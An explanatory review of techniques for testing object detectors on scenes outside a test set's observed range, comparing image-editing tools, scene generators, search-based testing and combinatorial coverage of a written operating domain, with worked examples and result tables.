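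DistroFair next places the person where the pixels under the lower part of the body are ground, such as road, pavement or dirt. It pastes distant objects before near ones so that a background figure cannot cover someone in the foreground. If a photograph has no room for enough new objects to take it outside the observed range, DistroFair skips it. This prevents absurd crowding, but photographs that are already crowded produce the fewest insertion tests. The tool doesn't place new objects behind existing ones, so people in its crowds tend to overlap less than people in real crowds.

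DistroFair deletes a class by masking every object of that class and filling the holes by inpainting, in which a model generates a plausible continuation of the surroundings. The mask may not cover an object's shadow, so a deleted car may leave a dark patch on the road. Rajan and colleagues acknowledge that the result can look unrealistic when the deleted class fills most of the picture.

To rotate an object, DistroFair picks one that nothing blocks, cuts it out, inpaints the hole, turns the cut-out and pastes it back at the same size. This rotates the object within the image but doesn't change the viewpoint. A standing person turned by 90° can pass for someone lying in the road, but a car seen from the side ends up standing on its bumper, which is outside the observed range but hardly a valid test of a street camera's detector.

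### Fifteen cars, three found, then two

DistroFair can check the edited image with either of two oracles. Both compare only the number of objects per class, not their boxes. Rajan and colleagues illustrate them with the photograph in which Microsoft's service found 3 of 15 cars. After the edit, it found 2.

The ground-truth oracle compares both results with the true count. The service was off by 12 before the edit and by 13 after it, so the edit caused one new error. The metamorphic oracle uses the service's first answer in place of the true count. The expected count was three cars and the service returned two, which is also one error.

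| | Ground-truth oracle | Metamorphic oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Reference count | 15 | 3 |
| Error before the edit | 12 | 0 |
| Error after the edit | 13 | 1 |
| New errors | 1 | 1 |
| New errors per reference object | 1/15 = 7% | 1/3 = 33% |

The lost car is an exclusion error, in which the count of an unedited class falls. Finding four cars after the edit would have been an inclusion error, in which the count rises. The metamorphic oracle counts this as an error even though four is closer to the truth than three. Rajan and colleagues defend this as a way to expose weaknesses. Their defense has some merit, because a service that detects a parked car only after someone pastes a dog into the picture is unstable, and a different edit might make the car disappear again. Under the ground-truth oracle, the same change gives 11 − 12 = −1, and the published algorithm adds this −1 to the total for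 cars, where it cancels an error from another photograph.

The true count of 15 has no effect on the number of new errors in this example. If the photograph contained 20 cars, the errors would be 17 and 18, and the difference would still be one. Whenever a service undercounts both before and after the edit, the true count cancels out and the two oracles agree on the number of new errors. Rajan and colleagues report that the metamorphic oracle flagged 69 of the 76 classes that the ground-truth oracle flagged, and conclude that it is a good substitute when labels are unavailable. Some of that agreement follows from the arithmetic, because the two oracles will often agree on services that miss most of the objects, like the one in this example.

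The "ground truth" also includes detections from all three services. Rajan and colleagues took the multiset union of these detections and the dataset's labels, which keeps the highest count from any source for each class. This adds objects that the annotators skipped, but it also adds false detections. If annotators marked 15 cars and one service reported 17 because it counted two reflections in a shop window, the reference count would be 17 for every service.

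DistroFair calculates each class's error rate by dividing the class's total new errors across all edited images by the total of its reference counts. It flags a class if this rate exceeds the mean rate over all classes. In most of the experiments, Rajan and colleagues first removed classes that occurred fewer than ten times, because their rates would be unreliable.

Comparing each class with the mean finds uneven performance, which suits a fairness tool but can mislead a safety team:

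| Error rates of three classes | Mean | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 1%, 1.3% | 1.1% | the third |
| 40%, 40%, 40% | 40% | none |
| 5%, 20%, 95% | 40% | the third |

Unless all the error rates are equal, at least one class is above the mean, so the rule flags a class even in an excellent service, but flags none in a service that is equally bad at everything. In the last row, a very poor class raises the mean so much that a class with a 20% error rate is not flagged. The rule also affects how many edited images count as failures, since Rajan and colleagues count an image only if it contributes errors to a flagged class. By that definition, about 21% of the images failed under the ground-truth oracle. The street team would do better to set a maximum acceptable error rate for each class.

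### Errors that DistroFair cannot detect

DistroFair sets the counts of the edited class to zero in both the original and edited images before it counts errors, so if it has added people, it ignores all people. Rajan and colleagues do this to avoid counting errors that the pasted objects introduce, such as a service failing to recognise a badly blended figure. The precaution is sensible, but it removes the errors that matter most to the street team. DistroFair can show that a crowd makes the service miss a traffic light, but not that the service merges two children into one or overlooks a person lying in the road, because in those cases the affected class is the edited one. MetaOD discards only the results for the inserted object and still checks the people who were already there.

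Comparing counts also hides errors that cancel out. If a detector stops detecting a car on the left after the edit and reports a false one on the right, the number of detected cars stays the same and DistroFair records no error.

*Controllable Multi-Object Insertion for Detection Data Augmentation* (2026) describes a comparison that would catch this swap. It uses a detector to evaluate edited images for training. The method runs the detector on the original and edited images and pairs boxes of the same class whose IoU is at least 0.50. An unpaired box in the edited image counts as an inserted object, and an unpaired box in the original counts as an object that the edit failed to preserve. Matching is less reliable for small objects because a shift of a few pixels can take their IoU below the threshold. A slightly misplaced pedestrian would then count as one person lost and another gained.

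When a detected box disappears after an edit, *Controllable Multi-Object Insertion for Detection Data Augmentation* treats the loss as damage done by the image generator, while MetaOD and DistroFair treat it as a mistake by the system under test. The detector's output alone can't show which explanation is right. Someone has to look at the image, or at least check that the edit didn't change the missing object's pixels.

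The simplest kind of damage occurs when a pasted person covers a parked bicycle. A detector that then misses the bicycle has made no error. Rajan and colleagues accept that their insertions can hide objects and leave artefacts, but argue that over a large sample these problems should affect all classes about equally. That seems unlikely, because DistroFair puts people on the ground, where they can cover bicycles and dogs but will seldom cover a traffic light on a high pole. A bicycle is also easier to cover than a lorry. Some classes could therefore have been flagged only because the pasted objects hid them more often.

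### Scene factors that DistroFair does not test well

Of DistroFair's three edits, only insertion reliably moves images out of the observed range. Deletion often leaves an image in range, because the minimum observed count for most classes was zero. Rajan and colleagues delete every object of a class, which they describe as an extreme case chosen for simplicity. Deleting fewer objects would rarely help, because a count can't go below zero.

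Rotation had the opposite problem, because every rotation counted as out of range, so the only in-range counterpart was the unedited photograph. For these reasons, Rajan and colleagues compared in-range and out-of-range edits only for insertion.

DistroFair scales every pasted object to the size that perspective requires and isn't designed to produce unusual sizes. A team worried about distant pedestrians would have to change the tool to place more people near the horizon, then check whether their pixel heights fall outside the observed range.

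The choice of systems also limits the results. Rajan and colleagues tested the cloud recognition services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft because they are prominent, mature products that support thousands of labels. The researchers call these services image classifiers, and how well they count cars doesn't show how accurately a detector draws boxes. Outsiders also don't know which images the companies used for their own tests. The ranges in the experiments came from samples of COCO and Cityscapes. Google's engineers may have checked scenes outside those ranges many times, so the experiments don't directly test the premise that developers neglect out-of-range scenes. A team could test that premise better with its own detector and test set.

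*ObjTest* uses similar edits to test real box detectors. It inserts, removes and replaces objects in images from COCO, PASCAL VOC and the driving dataset BDD100K, then runs three sizes of YOLOv5, a detector family from 2020, on the results. Before an insertion, software removes the background from object images and a person selects the clean ones. *ObjTest* saves labels with each new image, so a tester can check whether the detector finds the pasted object. DistroFair's oracles ignore the pasted object.

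### Stricter placement and a softer oracle

Later work on driving systems has used stricter rules for editing and looser rules for comparing outputs. *Generate Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (Guo, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents V2XGen, which edits LiDAR scans instead of photographs. A LiDAR scan records the points where the sensor's laser beams hit something. V2XGen tests systems that combine scans from several vehicles to detect cars in three dimensions, so an edit has to look right from every vehicle.

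V2XGen requires an inserted car to stand on the road as seen from each vehicle, and its box must not overlap any existing box. At least one of the cooperating vehicles must have a view of the car that is less than 90% blocked. V2XGen then simulates each vehicle's laser beams to work out which points the new car would produce. It removes the background points that the car would hide and any part of the car that other objects would hide. DistroFair has no equivalent of this last step for the people it pastes in.

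To delete an object, V2XGen removes the points inside its labelled box and reconstructs what was behind it. It extends the road surface across the gap and simulates new laser hits on it. If the deleted car had partly hidden another one, V2XGen puts a car model of the same size in the hidden car's place and simulates a scan of it. This leaves fewer obvious holes than only deleting points, but the scan now contains an invented car where the original had part of a real one.

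V2XGen's metamorphic oracle also covers the edited object. After an insertion, the system should return everything it returned before, plus the new car. After a deletion, it should return everything it returned before except the deleted car. Guo and colleagues found exact equality "too strict", because a small shift in a bounding box would count as an error and produce many false alarms. They instead used a looser criterion based on average precision, following LiRTest, an earlier tool for testing LiDAR detectors.

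Suppose a system found four cars and V2XGen adds a fifth, so the expected output is five boxes. If the system returns all five a few centimetres out of place, a test for exact equality fails, but AP is still 1 with the expected boxes as labels and an IoU threshold of 0.5. If the system misses one car and reports no false ones, recall reaches only 0.8. Guo and colleagues calculate AP by averaging the precision at eleven recall levels (0, 0.1, ..., 1), which here gives 9/11, or 0.82.

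The tester still has to decide how low the score can fall before the test fails. Eleven recall levels are also coarse for crowded scenes. With fifty expected boxes and no false ones, missing one car and missing five both give a score of 10/11, or 0.91. A team that tests crowded scenes should therefore keep the list of unmatched boxes as well as the score.

Guo and colleagues retrained six systems on V2XGen's scenes, and AP on the original test scenes rose by between 2.2 and 8.8 points. This is more encouraging than MetaOD's gain, since the systems started with an AP of 55 or higher. But V2XGen's scenes were made by editing scans from half of the original test set, so some of the improvement may come from training on the same streets.

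V2XGen changes existing cars only within narrow limits, which Guo and colleagues set to keep the scenes realistic. It scales each dimension by a factor of 0.9 to 1.1 and turns a car by 5° to 30° about its vertical axis, so that the car keeps its general direction of travel. A car up to 10% longer or 30° askew may well lie inside the observed range of any large driving dataset. With these limits, V2XGen cannot produce a car stopped sideways across the lane unless the original scene already contained one at a steep angle.

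## Generating scenes with chosen poses, sizes and object types

To test a detector on a car stopped sideways across the lane, a team may have to generate the whole scene, which lets it choose the car's pose, size and type. The best argument for generating scenes is that it separates causes. Distant pedestrians in street photographs are small, but they also tend to be hazier, nearer the horizon and partly hidden, so the photographs alone don't show which of these makes a detector miss them. In a generated scene, the team can show the same pedestrian in the same light against the same wall, first 80 pixels tall and then 20. If the detector finds the pedestrian only in the first image, the smaller size caused the miss.

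Pasting objects into photographs isolates a factor less well than generating the whole scene. Pasting in a fifth person, for example, raises the count but also adds a cut edge and may hide something. Generating a scene isolates the factor only if the generator changes what the team set it to change and nothing else, and generators differ a lot in how well they do this. Hofmeijer and colleagues note that researchers have explored synthetic images much less for testing than for training.

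### Simulators and diffusion models

Because a simulator holds a three-dimensional model of the scene, it can compute an exact box for every object and turn one car without changing the rest of the street. *Scenic* (2020) presents a programming language for describing such scenes. In its experiments, the researchers used a plugin to place cars in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, then ran SqueezeDet, a detector for driving scenes, on the resulting images. They could choose among 13 car models and 14 kinds of weather, and set the time of day and each car's position and colour. The car models and weather alone make 182 combinations, and adding headings in steps of 10° would raise that to 6,552.

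Most random scenes are useless. *Scenic* points out that if a program places twelve cars at random, some will face sideways or backwards and others will overlap. A Scenic program therefore includes constraints that rule out unwanted scenes. *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors* (2019) used the same language, game and detector. In one of its examples, a second car stands at up to 90° to the camera car's heading, as if sticking out into traffic, and the constraints exclude any scene that shows only the front half of that car. This keeps the test simple, but constraints can also remove valid tests, since half-visible cars are common on real streets.

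Even when a team controls the scene exactly, resizing the images can change the sizes and proportions of the objects in the detector's input. The game produced 1920 × 1200 pixel images, which *Scenic* resized to 1248 × 384 for SqueezeDet. If it did this without cropping, each car kept 65% of its width but only 32% of its height, so a car of 200 × 100 pixels became one of 130 × 32. A team that tests size or orientation should measure both after resizing.

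The main drawback of simulators is labour, since someone has to model every car, building and tree. Diffusion models need no 3D models. They learn from huge collections of images to turn random noise into a picture that matches a text prompt, and they can produce varied, photographic scenes. But a prompt gives poor control over geometry. Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2023), in *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*, prompted the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 1.5 for a blue sports car, rotated by 50°, in the middle of a grey background. Over four attempts, the orientation was neither consistent nor correct, part of the car was outside the frame, and the model mixed up the colours of the car and the background. A diffusion model doesn't return bounding boxes either, so the team must label the picture or trust that the object is where the prompt specified.

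### Turning and shrinking a car with SCROD

SCROD (Segment Control Rotate Outpaint Detect) uses several models, each of which controls a single property. It starts from a real photograph of a car seen from the side.

1. A segmentation model cuts the car out of the photograph. The choice of photograph sets the type of car.
2. An edge detector traces the car's lines, and a diffusion model called ControlNet paints a new car that follows them in the colour named in the prompt. SCROD cuts out the result again.
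3. A third model, Zero-1-to-3, predicts how the car would look after a turn by a chosen angle about its vertical axis. Another model sharpens the result.
4. Ordinary image scaling shrinks the car by a chosen factor and moves it to a chosen place.
5. The background is either a plain colour or a scene that a diffusion model paints around the car from a prompt, a technique called outpainting.

Boreiko and colleagues list running times for these steps that total about 50 seconds on a data-centre GPU, although one recoloured car can be reused at many angles and sizes. Unlike DistroFair, SCROD turns a car by changing the viewpoint, so the car stays upright.

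In the last step, the standard model repeatedly extended the car beyond its outline, which made the object larger than the researchers had specified. They retrained the model on 19,721 images from COCO and BDD100K until it kept the car within its outline and added matching shadows and reflections.

Boreiko and colleagues first tested detectors on 11 plain background colours. They repeated each combination with 16 random seeds, the numbers that fix a generator's random choices. For the combinations they report, the table gives the share of images in which each detector missed the car or misclassified it. An angle of 0° is a side view and −90° is end-on.

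| Car and background | Angle | Shrunk by | FCOS | RetinaNet v2 | Faster R-CNN v2 | YOLOv5n | YOLOv5x6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports car on grey | −50° | 6 | 50% | 4% | 100% | 70% | 0% |
| Yellow sports car on grey | 0° | 2 | 31% | 100% | 0% | 94% | 50% |
| Pink Smart car | −90° | 2 | 100% | 55% | 19% | 100% | 38% |
| Saloon on blue | 0° | 6 | 8% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Black sports car on blue | −90° | any | 90% | 96% | 94% | 98% | 83% |
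| All combinations tested | | | 30% | 17% | 27% | 59% | 7% |

Faster R-CNN mostly labelled the small sports car on a grey background "airplane", and RetinaNet labelled the yellow one "motorcycle". Boreiko and colleagues argue that the generator did not cause these errors, because most of them affect one detector much more than the others. This is some evidence for their view, but one detector may be sensitive to traces of image generation that don't affect the others. The argument also fails for the black sports car, on which all five detectors did badly. That car may be hard to recognise from the front or rear, or Zero-1-to-3 may have generated it poorly.

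The errors also appeared on painted backgrounds, with 16 versions of each scene. FCOS classified a purple SUV on a foggy beach as a bus in all 16 versions. When the researchers shrank the SUV by a factor of 2 instead of 4.5, FCOS correctly classified it as a car in 13. FCOS also classified a purple coupé on a street as a suitcase in all 16 versions when the coupé was turned by −80°, but classified it correctly in all 16 at −70°. Faster R-CNN made no errors on either of the original scenes.

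The detector's label changed from suitcase to car after a turn of 10°, but the experiment did not hold quite everything else fixed. All 16 coupé images contain the same generated car on different backgrounds, so a badly drawn car at −80° would affect all of them. Zero-1-to-3 generated the car at −70° separately, so it may differ in more than its angle. In another example, the researchers fixed an "airplane" error by enlarging the car and changing the background to black, so it is unclear which change mattered. A 3D model of a car would avoid unwanted differences between angles, because its shape and paint stay the same.

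Boreiko and colleagues did not compare their angles and sizes with the observed range of any test set. Nearly end-on views of cars are common, and COCO probably contains many. So although SCROD shows that particular combinations of pose, size and colour cause errors, it doesn't show that errors are more common outside the observed range. Each image also contains only one car, so SCROD can't test the effect of the number of objects or of objects hiding one another.

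### Unusual objects on the road

A team can test the range of classes by adding objects that no street dataset contains to photographs of roads. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025; presented at the WACV conference in 2026) does this by inpainting, which leaves most of the photograph unchanged. The aim was to find out what newer open-vocabulary detectors miss, since they have learned from so much data that their gaps are hard to guess.

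The researchers designed their first method to produce as much variety as possible. It uses LostAndFound, a dataset of street photographs in which toys, animals and other small hazards lie on the road. They kept the 179 photographs with exactly one labelled object of at least 3,000 pixels. For each, they chose up to four words at random from the dictionary database WordNet and combined them into a prompt for a "hybrid" of those things. Stable Diffusion then painted the hybrid into an oval over the original object. They made 20 versions of each photograph and discarded the 41 images in which the model produced no proper object, leaving 3,539.

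The second method produces recognisable objects. The researchers used ChatGPT to list objects that are unusual in street scenes, such as a crocodile, a sofa or a vacuum cleaner. They then used the diffusion model to paint one of these over an existing object on the road in images from NuImages, a driving dataset. After removing failed images by hand, they had 4,102 left.

They tested four open-vocabulary detectors and one classical detector, Faster R-CNN trained on COCO. The open-vocabulary detectors received five vague prompts, such as "object" and "obstacle on the street". The table compares results on real LostAndFound objects and on the hybrids, using the prompt that worked best for each detector on the real objects. "Area" is the area under the precision-recall curve at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The shares of missed objects are calculated from the counts of misses in the preprint.

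| Detector | Prompt | Area, real | Area, synthetic | Missed, real | Missed, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | "object" | 0.65 | 0.66 | 14% | 16% |
| YOLO-World | "object on the street" | 0.59 | 0.29 | 26% | 49% |
| OmDet-Turbo | "object" | 0.37 | 0.39 | 15% | 25% |
| MDETR | "object . animal . person" | 0.36 | 0.21 | 11% | 37% |
| Faster R-CNN | none | 0.02 | 0.04 | 79% | 38% |

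The shares of missed objects are easier to interpret than the areas, because LostAndFound doesn't label everything in its photographs and a detector loses precision when it correctly finds an unlabelled object. All four open-vocabulary detectors missed a larger share of the hybrids than of the real objects, though only slightly larger for Grounding DINO. Faster R-CNN missed a far smaller share of the hybrids than of the real objects.

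With the prompt "object", Grounding DINO's score under COCO's ten-threshold scoring fell from 0.55 on real objects to 0.20 on hybrids. Mütze and colleagues suggest that the hybrids may not look realistic enough. The labels are a likelier cause, because each hybrid is still scored against the box of the object it replaced. If a hybrid fills two-thirds of that box, a detection that fits the hybrid exactly has an IoU of only 0.67 and fails at the stricter thresholds. The second method tended to draw smaller objects, which made the mismatch worse, and the researchers lowered the IoU threshold to 0.1 when scoring that method.

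Grounding DINO missed 16% of the hybrids when prompted with "object" and 54% when prompted with "something on the street", although a person would take both to mean much the same. A failure rate for an open-vocabulary detector therefore measures the detector and its prompt together.

### Location and object type

In LostAndFound, the detectors missed nearly every hybrid in some scenes and none in most others. Mütze and colleagues made four synthetic sets with different settings and ranked the scenes in each by the number of misses. The rankings from the synthetic sets correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 with each other and at 0.44 to 0.61 with those from the real photographs. The objects were different every time, so which object was used can't have mattered much. But each scene always had its object in the same place, so either the scene or the object's position might explain the misses.

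To separate the two, the researchers took single scenes and painted random objects at 2,000 random places on and around the road. Grounding DINO missed objects in clusters, such as the lower right corner of one photograph, and found nearly all of them elsewhere in the same scene. Scenes where it had missed almost everything at the original spot also had areas where it did well. In a NuImages photograph, the misses still clustered when every object was a robot. The clusters moved when the researchers changed the scene, the prompt or the detector, so a map of blind spots made for one combination can't be reused for another.

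The two experiments are consistent. Changing the object in a fixed place had little effect, while changing the place of a fixed type of object had a large effect. One reason for caution is that hybrids blended from four random words often don't resemble any particular object, so they may differ less to a detector than their prompts suggest. Another is that the LostAndFound experiment used a box of 100 × 130 pixels at every position. An object filling that box might be a toy near the camera but would be very large far down the road, so place and apparent real-world size changed together. The robot experiment has the same problem unless its boxes were scaled with perspective.

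For the street team, the result suggests recording where objects are in the image as well as their count, orientation, size and class. A test set could cover those last four factors and still have no pedestrian in the lower right corner of any image.

### Blank ovals and empty patches

Early in the project, Grounding DINO seemed to detect synthetic content rather easily, and Mütze and colleagues wondered whether it was reacting to traces of the painting instead of to the objects. They replaced the objects with other content and counted how often Grounding DINO detected something when given the prompt "object on the street". The first two rows give the results for real objects and hybrids with the same prompt.

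| Content at the marked place | Detected |
|---|---|
| Real object | 162 of 179 |
| Painted hybrid | 2,605 of 3,539 |
| White oval | 175 of 179 |
| Grey oval | 162 of 179 |
| Patch of road copied from elsewhere in the scene | 1 of 16 |
| Failed inpainting that left only background | 0 of 21 |

Grounding DINO detected a plain grey oval exactly as often as a real object. A sharp outline against the road is apparently enough for a detection, which helps explain why the type of object mattered so little. It is debatable whether an oval should count as a false detection, since a white disc in the road is arguably an object on the street.

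The last two rows are more reassuring, since neither inpainting alone nor the edges of a copied patch set off the detector. But the samples are small, and zero detections in 21 images are compatible with a true rate of up to 13% at 95% confidence. Mütze and colleagues also darkened hybrids that looked too bright, and in the examples they inspected, the confidence scores stayed about the same or rose.

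All these checks test whether the painting makes objects easier to find. But the study's main claims are about objects that detectors miss, so the team would need to know whether the painting can also make objects harder to find. With this prompt, Grounding DINO missed 26% of the hybrids but only 9% of the real objects, and the checks don't show how much of that gap comes from the way the hybrids look. Members of the group have since used synthetic unusual objects to train detectors, in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026).

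### Small objects that the generator leaves out

The 3,000-pixel minimum in the street-scene study excludes objects smaller than about 55 × 55 pixels. Many of the pedestrians the street team is concerned about are much smaller, and generators perform worst at these sizes. *TOGBench* (Jeong, You and Kim, 2026) measured this on aerial photographs, in which half the objects are less than about 12 pixels across. The study took the layouts of 500 real scenes, which list the class and box of 4,459 objects such as vehicles, ships and bridges. It generated a new image from each layout using a diffusion model, FLUX.1-dev, with an add-on that accepts layouts.

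To see what the model had drawn, the researchers ran three detectors on the real and the generated images and compared the results. Detectors miss some real objects too, so the benchmark reports a relative shortfall. If R is the score on real images and G the score on generated ones, the shortfall is

s = (R − G)/R,

or zero if the generated images do better. If the detectors find 80% of the real vehicles and 60% of the generated ones, the shortfall in presence is 0.25. The same formula gives shortfalls for placement (the average IoU of the objects found) and for class. Size has a similar formula based on the share of objects drawn more than 30% too large or correspondingly too small.

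| Method | Presence | Placement | Class | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt only | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Layout, default settings | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Layout, double resolution | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Layout, with both of the researchers' changes | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

In scenes generated with a layout and default settings, the detectors found about a third fewer objects than in the real scenes and misclassified a much larger share of those they found. The text-only row looks worse than it should, because that model was not given the objects' positions and may have drawn them elsewhere.

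The cause is largely the grid on which the model reads the layout. Each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels, and 77% of the objects are smaller than that, so most objects share a cell with the ground around them. Objects also cover only about 1.5% of the area in the training layouts, so missing them adds little to the training loss. Jeong and colleagues tripled the weight of the object areas in training and increased the layout's influence on image generation. Together, the two changes more than halved the shortfall in presence.

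Suppose the street team requests ten distant pedestrians, the generator draws seven, and the detector finds all seven. The detector has made no mistake, but an oracle that compares its boxes with the layout counts three missed people. In general, if the generator draws a share g of the requested objects and the detector finds a share r of those, the team measures a recall of g × r. With invented but plausible figures, a detector that finds 90% of pedestrians at every size would produce this result:

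| | Drawn (g) | True recall (r) | Measured recall (g × r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large pedestrians | 98% | 90% | 88% |
| Small pedestrians | 65% | 90% | 59% |

The team would conclude that its detector fails on small pedestrians, although only the generator does. Generating more images would not help, because they would all have the same bias. Other generator errors also look like detector errors. An object drawn in the wrong place usually counts as one miss and one false positive. If the generator draws a ship where the layout has a vehicle, a correct "ship" detection counts as a class error. Detections of objects that were not in the layout count as false positives. In the real scenes, the three detectors reported an average of 4.7 boxes per image that matched nothing in the layout, compared with 10.1 in the default generated scenes.

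Standard measures of image quality don't reveal the problem. CLIPScore, for example, rates how well a picture matches its prompt, but it first shrinks the picture to 224 pixels a side, which makes these objects nearly invisible. The text-only model had the highest CLIPScore of all the methods.

A team can use TOGBench to estimate how far to trust a generator on average, but not to determine whether a particular object is missing from a particular image. An object that no detector finds may be absent, or it may be present but hard to see, which is the case the team is looking for. A person has to check the image, as Mütze and colleagues did when they removed failed images. The benchmark's numbers also come from one generator and mostly from overhead images, so they don't give the omission rate for pedestrians in a street view. Other generators that read layouts on a similarly coarse grid will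 probably also have difficulty with objects smaller than a grid cell.

### Steering a simulator towards failures

SCROD tries every combination on a list, which takes too long as the list grows. A search algorithm can instead use the results so far to choose the next scene. *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (Attaoui and Pastore, 2025) presents ORBIT, which does this for a network that segments pictures of Mars into classes such as rock, sand and soil. The method would transfer to object detectors, although this network is not one.

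The search controls the position and direction of a simulated rover's camera. It begins with 12 random settings. For each one, the simulator renders the view, a second network makes it look like a real photograph of Mars, and the segmentation network processes the result. ORBIT then scores the setting on how poorly the segmentation network performs and how much the image differs from those already saved. It keeps the best settings, mixes and slightly alters them to get new ones, and repeats this for 100 generations. It gives a bad score to any image that is at least 70% sky, to keep the search away from pointless views.

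Measuring performance normally requires correct labels, and many simulators can't supply them. PANGU, which space companies use to render planets and asteroids, doesn't output the labels for this task, so ORBIT estimates performance in other ways. The most successful version mirrors the image and checks whether the network's output is mirrored too. If it isn't, at least one of the two outputs must be wrong. This check is called a metamorphic oracle. For an object detector, the team would check whether the predicted boxes are mirrored.

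Attaoui and Pastore ran each version ten times, then used the true labels to evaluate the network on the saved images. The measure was the mean IoU over classes, calculated between areas of pixels instead of boxes, so lower values mean the search found harder images.

| What guided the search | Median of mean IoU |
|---|---|
| Mirrored images | 0.44 |
| Added noise | 0.48 |
| Unfamiliar activity inside the network | 0.50 |
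| True labels | 0.50 |
| Variation when parts of the network are switched off at random | 0.63 |
| Nothing (random settings) | 0.64 |

Mirroring did slightly better than true labels, which is encouraging for teams that have no labels. Switching off parts of the network did barely better than chance. All the guided versions saved more varied images than random generation did, partly because the search doesn't add an image that is too similar to one it has saved. The images that the mirroring version found were only slightly harder than real test photographs. The network averaged 0.46 on them, 0.49 on the real photographs and 0.62 on random synthetic images, so much of the search's advantage came from making the synthetic scenes as hard as the real ones.

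Searching makes omissions by the generator more dangerous. Attaoui and Pastore describe a search that turns the rover until a small rock comes into view, but the network that adds realism leaves the rock out. If the search is looking for disagreement with the simulator's labels, it counts this image as a failure and looks for similar ones. Even if the generator omits objects from only 1% of random images, these omissions could cause a much larger share of the reported failures. Mirroring avoids this problem because it compares the network under test only with itself. In the experiments behind the table, the researchers reduced the risk by generating the realistic images directly from the label maps, which a team without labels can't do.

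A search for failures also can't measure the failure rate, because the images it saves are not a representative sample. Attaoui and Pastore recommend sorting them into groups of similar scenes, labelling about five from each group by hand, and judging whether the errors in that group would matter. For example, if the network detects a rock where there is only sand, the rover may only take a slightly longer path.

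## Covering a written description of the operating domain

A search like ORBIT's has no natural end, because there is always another camera setting to try. Safety engineers prefer a finite list, so they write down the conditions in the operating domain and look for any that the test set lacks.

The observed range is a worse target than a written domain because it depends on which photographs the team happened to take. The street team's 300 photographs show at most four people. If photograph 301 shows six, a picture of five is now in range, though neither the street nor the detector has changed. Suppose the written domain specifies up to 30 people on the crossing, by day and by night. The team then needs pictures of 12 people and of 30. If all its night photographs show one person, it also needs night pictures of three people, even though three is inside the observed range. It doesn't need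 a picture of a car standing on its bumper, because that is outside the domain as well as the observed range.

Writing down the operating domain before testing settles many disputes about which scenes are valid, because nobody has yet seen a failure they might want to dismiss as unrealistic. It also makes clear who is responsible. According to *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), OpenODD, a standard for describing the domains of driving systems, requires manufacturers to supply a defined domain and makes operators responsible for using the system only inside it.

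### Factors, bins and constraints

OpenODD groups conditions into scenery (such as road types), environment (such as weather and lighting), and dynamic objects (such as vehicles and pedestrians). Engineers break these groups into factors and divide each factor into bins. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) points out that engineers must reduce a continuous factor to a finite set of values before they can count combinations. For crowding, a team could use a bin such as "5 to 9 people", because "crowded" is too vague to check off.

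Constraints then remove impossible scenes. In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues (2020) used ten factors to describe a child crossing in front of a car, including time of day, fog, road condition and the contrast between the child and the background. These factors gave 11,520 combinations. For illustration, the researchers assumed that a wet or icy road always shows reflections. Wet and icy are two of the five road conditions, and half of their combinations had no reflections, so the constraint removed 11,520 × 2/5 × 1/2 = 2,304 combinations and left 9,216. A mistaken constraint is hard to notice afterwards because the scenes it removes are no longer on the list. If a wet road can look dull in thick fog, for example, this constraint has removed a scene that should have been tested.

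The team also must find out which bins its photographs already fill. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) plans new recordings of city traffic by comparing the defined domain with the recorded one, but notes that some elements of a domain are harder to find in existing datasets than others. The team may also need to translate conditions on the whole system into conditions on images. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a project that did this for camera-guided aircraft landing and then checked a runway dataset, LARD, against the image conditions.

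### Counting combinations

The usual measure comes from software testing. For combinations of t factors,

t-way coverage = valid combinations present in the test set / valid combinations required.

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) applies combinatorial coverage to machine learning. This measure counts single values when t = 1 and pairs, such as a bus seen from behind, when t = 2. NIST, the US standards institute, points out that testers can measure coverage on any test suite, including one not designed around combinations.

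Suppose the street team lists four count bins (1, 2–4, 5–9 and 10–30 objects), eight orientations, three sizes and ten classes. In each test, one focal object supplies the orientation, size and class, while the count describes the whole image. There are 4 × 8 × 3 × 10 = 960 full combinations. The number of pairs is

4×8 + 4×3 + 4×10 + 8×3 + 8×10 + 3×10 = 218.

Full pair coverage needs at least 80 tests, because there are 80 pairs of orientation and class, and the focal object in each test can show only one of them. Each test contains six pairs, one for every choice of two factors, but dividing the total number of pairs by six gives only 37 tests, which is too few.

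Exactly 80 tests can cover every pair. One way is to number the orientations 0 to 7 and the classes 0 to 9, make one test for each orientation-class pair, and add its two numbers. The remainder after dividing the sum by 4 determines the count bin, and the remainder after dividing by 3 determines the size. These tests also cover the other 138 pairs.

| Factors combined | Combinations required | Tests needed, at least |
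|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 10 |
| 2 | 218 | 80 |
| 3 | 776 | 320 |
| 4 | 960 | 960 |

Ten tests, one for each class, can include all 25 single values, but they contain at most 60 pairs, so at least 158 pairs (72%) are missing. Taking more photographs may not add the missing pairs. If every bus in the street set drives across the camera's view, ten thousand photographs will show buses from the side and plenty of other vehicles from behind, but no bus from behind.

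### Pair coverage of driving datasets

Gladisch and colleagues at Bosch already had eight simulated scenes for their crossing example. The reflection constraint had removed 2,304 full combinations but only two pairs of factor values, leaving 321 pairs to cover. The eight scenes covered 175 of these, or 54.5%. PICT, an open-source test generator, covered the rest with 15 more tests. Without the existing scenes, it needed 21 tests to cover every pair. Covering every combination of values for three factors took 73 tests, and for four factors it took 210.

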